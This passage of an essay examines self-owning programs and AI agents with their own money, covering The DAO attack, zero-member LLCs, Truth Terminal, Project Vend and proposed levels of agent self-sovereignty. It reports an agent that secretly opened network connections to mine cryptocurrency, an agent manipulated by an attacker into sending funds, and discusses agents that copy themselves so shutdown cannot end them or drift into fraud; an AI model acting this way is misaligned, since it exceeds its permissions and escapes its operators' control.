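The owner of such a computer could switch the program off, or alter it to send him all its money. Buterin proposed spreading the program over many computers and splitting its private key among them. With a thousand computers, any 501 could use the key together, but no fewer. The work grows with the cube of the number of computers, from about a thousand steps for ten computers to about a billion for a thousand. Because the method is so slow, he would have used it only for the company's core decisions.

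An attacker could still pretend to be thousands of computers and join with all of them. In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), Buterin suggested making each computer put up a deposit of, say, 100 bitcoins. An attacker facing a thousand honest computers would then need more than 100,000 bitcoins to gain a majority.

Giving the company reliable information is harder. A program can check that a number is prime, but not how warm it is in Berlin. It could ask many people and pay only those whose answers were close to the median, but this fails when they all gain from the same error. Buterin's example is a currency that issues more coins when its price is high and gives the new coins to the people who report the price. If the true price is $114, each of them can safely report $115. Once $115 is the median, they can report $116, and so on. He also saw no way for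 the program to cope with a supplier that closed or changed its website, except by asking people for help, and he called the whole arrangement "software directing humans".

The following spring, Buterin (2014) tried to sort out the terms in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. In a decentralized organization, people make the decisions under rules that a blockchain enforces. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), the software makes the decisions and people have peripheral roles. He told the two apart by whether it is a fault for a majority of members to agree among themselves to direct the organization as they like. It is a fault in a DAO, but a decentralized organization is meant to work that way.

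Buterin counted Bitcoin as an imperfect DAO. In 2013, one version of its software accepted an entry that another version rejected, and the record split in two. The operators of the largest groups of computers met in an online chat and agreed which version to support, and about six hours later that version had prevailed.

### A forest that sells its own trees

Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire applied these ideas to land. In terra0, an art project that began at the Berlin University of the Arts, the founders buy a forest and sign it over to a smart contract in exchange for tokens, which represent a debt. A program counts the trees in satellite pictures every six months, and the contract calculates how many logging licences it can sell without shrinking the forest. The buyers, who may be firms or individuals, fell and remove the trees. The contract uses the proceeds to buy back the tokens. Once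 it has them all, no person has a claim on the forest, and further proceeds can be saved to buy more land.

The white paper estimates that a hectare of spruce costs €10,000 and grows up to ten cubic metres of wood a year. At €30 a cubic metre, that brings in €300 a year, which would pay off the debt in about 33 years, ignoring interest and running costs. In a later interview with Garutti, also titled *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?*, Seidler said the lenders would receive a small profit. If they charged 2% interest, repayment would take about 55 years. At 3%, interest would use up the whole €300 each year and the forest would never own itself.

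In its simplest form, the contract follows fixed rules, and the founders must adjust the program by hand whenever the forest buys land. The most ambitious form would set up independent versions of itself with different settings, each more competitive than the last. Seidler said such plans came from the idea of "production for the sake of production, forest for the sake of forest", and drew more on science fiction than on the AI of the time. He now wanted protocols that people could contribute to without an AI giving them orders.

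Outland, an art magazine, calls the original plan extremely difficult to realize and reports that terra0 tried the concept on plants in exhibitions. One obstacle is that a contract can hold ether by itself but can't be registered as a landowner. Peaster (2025), in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum*, describes the workaround used for terra0's latest forest, about 100 km from Berlin. A German non-profit association owns the land and must carry out an online council's decisions if they are lawful and fit the project's mission. The council's members have bought digital artworks linked to plots in the forest. The project has given up both self-ownership and timber sales because it also aims to take the forest out of the market altogether.

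### The DAO

The best-known early attempt at a DAO was called The DAO. In the spring of 2016, people sent about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, to a smart contract and received tokens in return. Anyone could propose a project for the contract to finance. Token holders voted in proportion to their holdings and hoped to share in the profits, while volunteers called curators checked who would receive the money. The DAO was therefore an investment fund with human owners, and its code replaced only the fund managers.

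A member who wanted to leave had to "split" from the fund by moving her share into a new contract, a "child DAO", and then wait several weeks. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that this complicated exit was the first thing that worried him. About three weeks before someone attacked The DAO, he and two colleagues published a warning not to use it.

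Buterin (2016) announced the attack on 17 June in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. The attacker had found that the contract paid out a departing member's share before it reduced her balance. On Ethereum, a payment to another program can set that program running, and the attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another split. If its share was 100 ether, the contract would send 100, receive a new request while the balance was still 100, and send another 100. Thirty rounds would bring in 3,000 ether. Sirer compares this to a cash machine that hands over the notes before it updates the account. The attacker took about $60 million worth of ether, or 5% of all the ether in existence.

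The stolen ether was now in a child DAO, and the waiting period applied to the attacker too, so people had about four weeks to respond. Nobody had the authority to return the money. Fortune (2016) reports that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal it back, with partial success. According to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, Buterin proposed a software update that would freeze the funds, while others wanted to change the record and recover them. An open letter in the attacker's name argued that he had only used the code as written and that taking the ether back would be theft.

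Jeffrey Wilcke of the Ethereum Foundation wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. It depended on which software people chose to run. On 20 July, most of them switched to a version with an exception in its rules. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the exception moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract that paid the members back. About 85% of miners, the people whose computers added new entries to the record, supported the change. Some who objected kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, which Sirer says is now worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum.

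People overruled The DAO's code by changing the system it ran on, without repairing the code or persuading the attacker to give in. They could do this because they owned the computers that made up the system. In that sense, the code's supposed control had always depended on their consent.

They don't always use this power. In 2017, a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people by disabling a contract that their wallets relied on. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but the community never agreed to one. The DAO's members had an unusually strong case, because so much of the currency was at stake and the waiting period left time to act. A self-owning program that did a little harm to many people might never provoke such a response.

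### Hard to stop and able to decide

People call a program autonomous either because it is hard to stop or because it can decide what to do in situations its programmers didn't foresee. The DAO was fairly hard to stop, but it could decide almost nothing. It counted votes and made payments, while people chose the projects. It could not detect a problem when the same member asked for her money a thirtieth time, as a human clerk probably would have.

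Computer viruses, which Buterin gives as an existing example of autonomous agents, are also hard to stop and have very little judgement. Many AI agents that companies sell today can plan hours of work but stop when the provider cuts them off. Alexander's ascended economy needs programs that are hard to stop and can also exercise judgement. Its investment fund would have to make the choices that The DAO left to its members.

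Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with blockchains could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". An agent that sold only software and rented its servers under many names would come closest to that description. Hearn's taxi would be easier to stop, because police could tow it away without needing access to its wallet.

### A company with no members

A private key lets a program spend money, but it doesn't let the program own a house or sue a supplier. The law professor Shawn Bayern suggested a way round this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, sets out the argument:

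1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that requires the company to act on a program's output and to continue even if it has no members.
3. She leaves the company, which keeps its property and can still make contracts and sue.

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute that dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York's law allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

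Lawyers usually object that a court would call this result absurd and find that the legislature never intended it. New York's wording gives them some support, because its time limit suggests a gap between two members, such as after a death. Bayern asks who would bring the case. A woman who sold her house to such a company and received her money could hardly demand the house back because she objects to software. But a tax office might also challenge the company, as might someone who was injured by one of its trucks and wanted to hold a person responsible.

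Bayern's better argument is that courts would struggle to distinguish companies with no members from ordinary ones. A company could keep one member who had promised in a contract never to interfere, or thousands who could act only unanimously. Such a company would be nearly as independent as one with no members, and a court could not easily forbid it without also forbidding ordinary businesses. However, its members might still have a right to the profits, so it would not necessarily be a self-owning agent.

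Legislators have moved part of the way towards the arrangement Bayern described, giving software a role in management while keeping people as members. Vermont lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. Wyoming passed a law for DAOs in 2021 that allowed software to manage a company, but only if people could update the smart contracts. In 2024 it added a legal form for non-profit DAOs, which must have at least 100 members.

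US courts have also been willing to treat DAOs as groups of people. In 2023, a federal court in California treated Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, as an association of its token holders and ordered it to pay a penalty of about $640,000. In 2024, another judge there allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that Lido DAO was a partnership, which could make large investors personally liable for its debts. Neither case involved a company without members, and no American court appears to have ruled on one.

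States generally let a company's home state govern its internal affairs, so Bayern thinks permission from one state could be enough for such a company to operate in the others. He also says only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous companies. That may be true of companies whose members have no power, but a state could rule out the memberless kind with one sentence requiring every LLC to have a member.

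## AI agents that hold money and pay for their own computing

Bayern's company without members would need a program capable of running it. In 2024, many people saw a chatbot called Truth Terminal as an early candidate. It posted on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet and soon held tokens worth more than a million dollars. Its maker, the researcher Andy Ayrey, said it spoke like a teenage boy and reasoned like a toddler.

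### Truth Terminal's money

Ayrey made the bot by fine-tuning Llama, an openly available language model, on about 500 megabytes of text. On 9 July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* describes the money as a grant for the bot's projects, which included launching a token.

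The Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that traders created the token, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), in response to the bot's posts. They promoted it, and the bot's own allocation rose in value to more than a million dollars. GOAT's total market value soon exceeded $225 million. Protos disputes a popular version of the story in which the AI invented its own currency.

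Truth Terminal had no customers in the ordinary sense; its money came from one donor and from people who hoped to resell a token at a higher price. CryptoRank, a crypto news site, later counted more than 500 donated tokens in its treasury, worth $43 million on paper, but selling them would have more or less ruined the projects behind them. If a wallet holds $1 million of a token and new buyers bring only $20,000 a day, the owner can't sell it for anything close to $1 million.

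ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* relays a post in which Ayrey said he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He said he would not touch its holdings until there was a transparent way to govern them. He personally owned 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him. By early 2025 he had decided to set up a foundation. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports a private sale of the bot's Fartcoin, on condition that the buyers held it "responsibly".

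Ayrey also influenced what the bot published, though he insisted that it wrote all its own posts. He told CIP that he chose among its alternative outputs and steered it towards the novel ones. A foundation would pass the keys from Ayrey to its directors. It might leave no person with a right to the profits, but people would still decide how to spend them.

### What other agents have earned

An agent would need to publish its customers, income and bills over several months to show that it supports itself, and none of the well-known agents seems to have done this. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful collection of examples and argues that self-funding AI is a near-term possibility.

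One agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and, according to its developer, earned about $200 in a week through the publishing platform, or about 10 cents a post. The paper doesn't give the agent's costs, but it mentions another system that its maker says can run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for servers, tools and everything else. One week's earnings are also weak evidence of future earnings, because platforms can change what they pay for or ban automated posts.

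Most agents with their own crypto wallets rely on issuing meme coins, which are tokens like GOAT whose price depends on attention. Qu and colleagues consider this fragile. It is also a poor test of whether an agent can support itself, because buyers are betting on the agent's fame and may not want anything it makes.

Freelance work would be a better test. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as animation and architectural design, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard in 2025. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, and an agent could still make a profit with a low success rate. If a project pays $200 and an attempt costs $10, the agent breaks even by succeeding once in twenty attempts. But few of the clients whose projects it failed would hire it again.

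### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues call an AI system self-sovereign if it can keep itself running, pay its own way and adapt without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels:

1. A person supplies the agent's accounts and computing, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down.
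3. The agent continues as a line of copies in different places, so that closing one copy does not end the line.
4. The agent also revises its methods and code when markets or rules change.

By this scale, Truth Terminal is at level 1 with a very large wallet, because Ayrey controlled the money. Level 2 has an exact condition, which is that expected revenue over some period must at least equal operating costs:

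$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

An agent's daily costs might be $35 for running the AI model, $5 for outside tools, $10 for rented computers, $2 for payment fees and $8 for work wasted on failed attempts, or $60 in all.

An agent that misses the condition can still last a long time on its savings. With $5,000 in its wallet and revenue of $40 a day, it loses $20 a day, so it survives for

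$$\frac{5{,}000}{60-40} = 250 \text{ days}$$

If the agent's costs fell by a third during that time, to $40, it would stop losing money. The price of computing has often fallen faster than that, so an agent with a generous donor could run at a loss until it covered its costs. But cheaper computing would also help its competitors, who might cut their prices.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival either, because revenue varies. Suppose the agent earns either nothing or $120 each day, with equal chances. It breaks even on average, but a long enough run of bad days will eventually empty its wallet, as happens to a gambler who plays a fair game for ever. If its average surplus is $\mu$ a day, its daily results vary by about $\sigma$, and it starts with $W$, its chance of ever going broke is roughly

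$$e^{-2\mu W/\sigma^2}$$

With an average surplus of $1 a day and a daily standard deviation ($\sigma$) of $60, the chance of eventually running out of money is about 6% for an agent that starts with $5,000 and about 76% for one that starts with $500. Qu and colleagues say that an agent needs reserves. These may matter as much as its earnings, and the first reserves have to come from a person.

At Level 3, an agent must do more than break even, because new copies cost money. Its line of copies persists only if new ones start up faster than people and companies shut old ones down. The paper gives no example of a self-funding agent that has kept this up. It also lists obstacles that more money wouldn't remove, such as small errors that accumulate over a long job and updates that damage abilities the agent already had.

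### Who keeps a copy's earnings?

When an agent copies itself, somebody has to decide where the copy's income goes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- Each copy has an independent wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer gets nothing.
- All copies share a wallet with the developer, who can take money out and thereby stop them from growing.
- Each copy has two wallets. It keeps one for its own costs and, when the balance passes a set limit, sends part of the surplus to another that it shares with the developer, like a tax.

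Only the first produces a self-owning agent. The paper expects the other two to appear earlier because they pay the developer.

Competition could later favour agents that keep all their earnings over agents that send a share to their developer. Suppose a new copy costs $1,000 to set up and each copy earns $10 a day after expenses. Copies that keep all of it double every 100 days, while copies that send half to the developer double every 200. After 1,000 days, one agent of the first kind has become 1,024 and one of the second kind has become 32. Real numbers would be far lower, because a thousand copies would soon be competing for the same customers. But a developer who takes a share still slows the growth of her agents, much as people who buy steel slow the growth of Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots.

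The motive for releasing an agent that pays its developer nothing is less obvious. The paper suggests curiosity or ideology, and points out that Bitcoin began as an experiment. Its agents follow a goal that the developer sets, such as surviving or earning steady revenue. Rosa Luxemburg asked who would keep ordering production that served no consumer. A developer could do so with a single written instruction, which the agent would keep following even if the developer lost interest.

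### An AI behind the counter

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether an AI could run a real business. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic's Claude managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, contacted suppliers and chatted with customers, while people did the physical work.

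The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts.

Later that year, Anthropic tried again with newer Claude models, better records of stock and costs, and a second AI as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credited the improved procedures more than the AI chief executive, which tended to approve whatever customers asked for. Claude also nearly agreed to buy onions at a fixed future price, until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. When *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away most of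 its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench uses simulated suppliers and customers instead of people. In the original February 2025 version, a model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task once. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing. In another run, it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

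Newer models do much better on the year-long Vending-Bench 2. Claude Opus 5's record average of $11,182 is a profit of about $29 a day on the initial $500. The agent with costs of $60 a day would still run out of money on this income. The comparison is rough because the dollars are simulated and a larger business might earn far more for the same computing.

These tests show that AI has quickly become much better at running a shop. In Project Vend, however, Anthropic provided the model, the premises and most of the customers, who worked in the building and found the shop amusing. A self-funding agent would have to find customers who didn't care that an AI was serving them.

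### Payments between programs

An agent that buys services needs a way to make very small payments. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), which proposes a blockchain economy of AI agents, gives a tenth of a cent as a possible price for one answer from an AI model. Card companies often charge at least 30 cents per payment, which is 300 times that price.

Small online payments have failed before. The web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but almost nobody used it. Allen and colleagues blame the effort of deciding whether each page was worth a few cents, which cheaper payment technology did not reduce. A program can avoid that effort by following a spending rule.

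The crypto exchange Coinbase started x402, a system that revives the old 402 code. When an agent requests data, the website replies with the code and a price, and the agent pays and repeats its request. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and a blockchain called Tempo, also lets an agent put down a deposit and sign a voucher for each purchase. The agent can then buy 10,000 answers at a tenth of a cent each and settle the bill with one $10 payment.

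*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, assessed how mature agent payment systems were by early 2026. It found that Stripe and Tempo's system was the most mature, with a live network. x402 had early users, Google's Agent Payments Protocol had no widely adopted implementation, and several other systems were still drafts.

There is little evidence of actual trade. The most concrete figure in the survey is more than $3 million in transactions between agents on Virtuals, a platform where people create AI agents and sell tokens in them. The figure is unaudited and comes from people proposing a new standard for such trade. If all of it were income for agents, $3 million would cover the running costs of about 137 agents for a year, at $60 a day each. The GOAT token's peak market value was at least 75 times as large, but market value doesn't measure spending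 on services.

The number of payments doesn't show how much of this is real trade. A developer who moves money between two of her own agents, to test them or to make them look busy, leaves the same kind of record as an agent that pays another for a translation somebody needs. A blockchain also doesn't show whether an agent or a person made a payment. Allen and colleagues think the crypto industry has mostly shown that agents can pay in this way, and should now measure whether it works better than the alternatives.

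Most of these systems use stablecoins, tokens that companies keep at a value of one dollar, to protect agents from swings in price. If an agent kept its $5,000 in ether and ether fell by 30%, it could run for 175 days instead of 250. But the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them, and do so when governments impose sanctions. An agent that holds them therefore gives a company with human managers some control over its savings.

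### A wallet is not independence

Allen and colleagues reject the claim, often made by sellers of wallets for AI agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous in either sense of the word. A wallet doesn't make an agent better at deciding what to do, and it doesn't make the agent harder to stop, since whoever runs the servers can still switch the agent off. It only lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, which ordinary banks and card companies can also offer. Xu, who wants agents to become economic equals of humans, concedes that every action they take today ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or keys.

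An AI agent with a wallet can do damage even when a person is in charge of it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe three incidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 on paper. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

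Banks can often reverse a mistaken payment, which is normally impossible on a blockchain, and Marino and Juels build their main argument on this difference. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and starts a pyramid scheme to do so, and they name three kinds of harm that could result. "Autonomy" means nobody can easily stop the scheme or return the money, because it runs as a smart contract. "Anonymity" means investigators may not be able to trace the scheme to the agent. "Automaticity" means the agent can recruit helpers, including criminals, because the contract guarantees their payment and they don't need to trust whoever is behind it.

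They also give reasons to think the danger is smaller than this suggests. Criminals and agents usually have to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money at some point, through companies that check identities. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and Ethereum's users reversed the theft from The DAO. The crimes are also arguably the same crypto crimes that people already commit, although agents work in large numbers and can cause harm that no human intended.

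Qu and colleagues worry more about how the need for income changes an agent over time. If fraud or spam pays better than honest work, an agent that keeps changing its methods to raise revenue may gradually turn to it. The case resembles Christiano's water filter company, except that a court could fine that company's shareholders. Self-funding agents could also push down the pay of human freelancers, especially programmers, and hire people for physical work. The paper calls this an inversion of AI's purpose, with people working to keep a machine going.

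The paper's preferred remedy is for courts to freeze or seize an agent's funds. The law could also hold responsible anyone who knowingly helped to release the agent or profited from it. The paper discusses letting people sue an agent directly and requiring it to carry insurance, but warns that developers might use the agent's legal status to avoid blame. Marino and Juels recommend spending limits, human approval for unusual payments, and smart contracts with a built-in way to stop them. These measures are practical when an agent's owner cooperates, but not when someone deliberately releases an agent without them.

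### Switching off, profiting and buying

| Case | Who could switch it off | Who profits | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, and later a foundation's directors | Other token holders, and whatever the keyholders fund | Token buyers, plus a donor |
| The blog-writing agent | Its developer or the platform | Its developer | The platform, which needs human readers |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic, if anyone | Office staff |
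| Agents on Virtuals | Whoever runs them | Their human backers | Other agents, usually for people |
| A future agent with an independent wallet | Its hosts, if they can identify it | Nobody | Probably people, at least at first |

None of the real cases is close to grade (c), production with neither human owners nor human buyers. Truth Terminal comes closest to having no human owner, since a foundation might leave its money without a human beneficiary, but it produced little except jokes and speculation. The agents on Virtuals come closest to having no human buyers because they sell to one another, but these sales are mostly intermediate demand as long as a person wants the final result.

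The scenario in the last row could become real without any change in the law, because an agent that sells only digital work needs no land or factory. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would limit the number of such agents but wouldn't prevent them altogether. That seems right for small agents doing cheap work. An agent that needs the most capable models has fewer providers to choose from, because a handful of companies run most of those models and can close its account.

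Xu describes agents that pay for computing and energy out of their own earnings as "closed loops". These agents cover their own expenses, but they are far from a closed production loop, in which the producers also make everything they use. When an agent rents a server, it pays a cloud company with human shareholders, which buys chips from factories with human engineers. Even a million self-owning agents would depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories owned by people, until some of the agents bought them.
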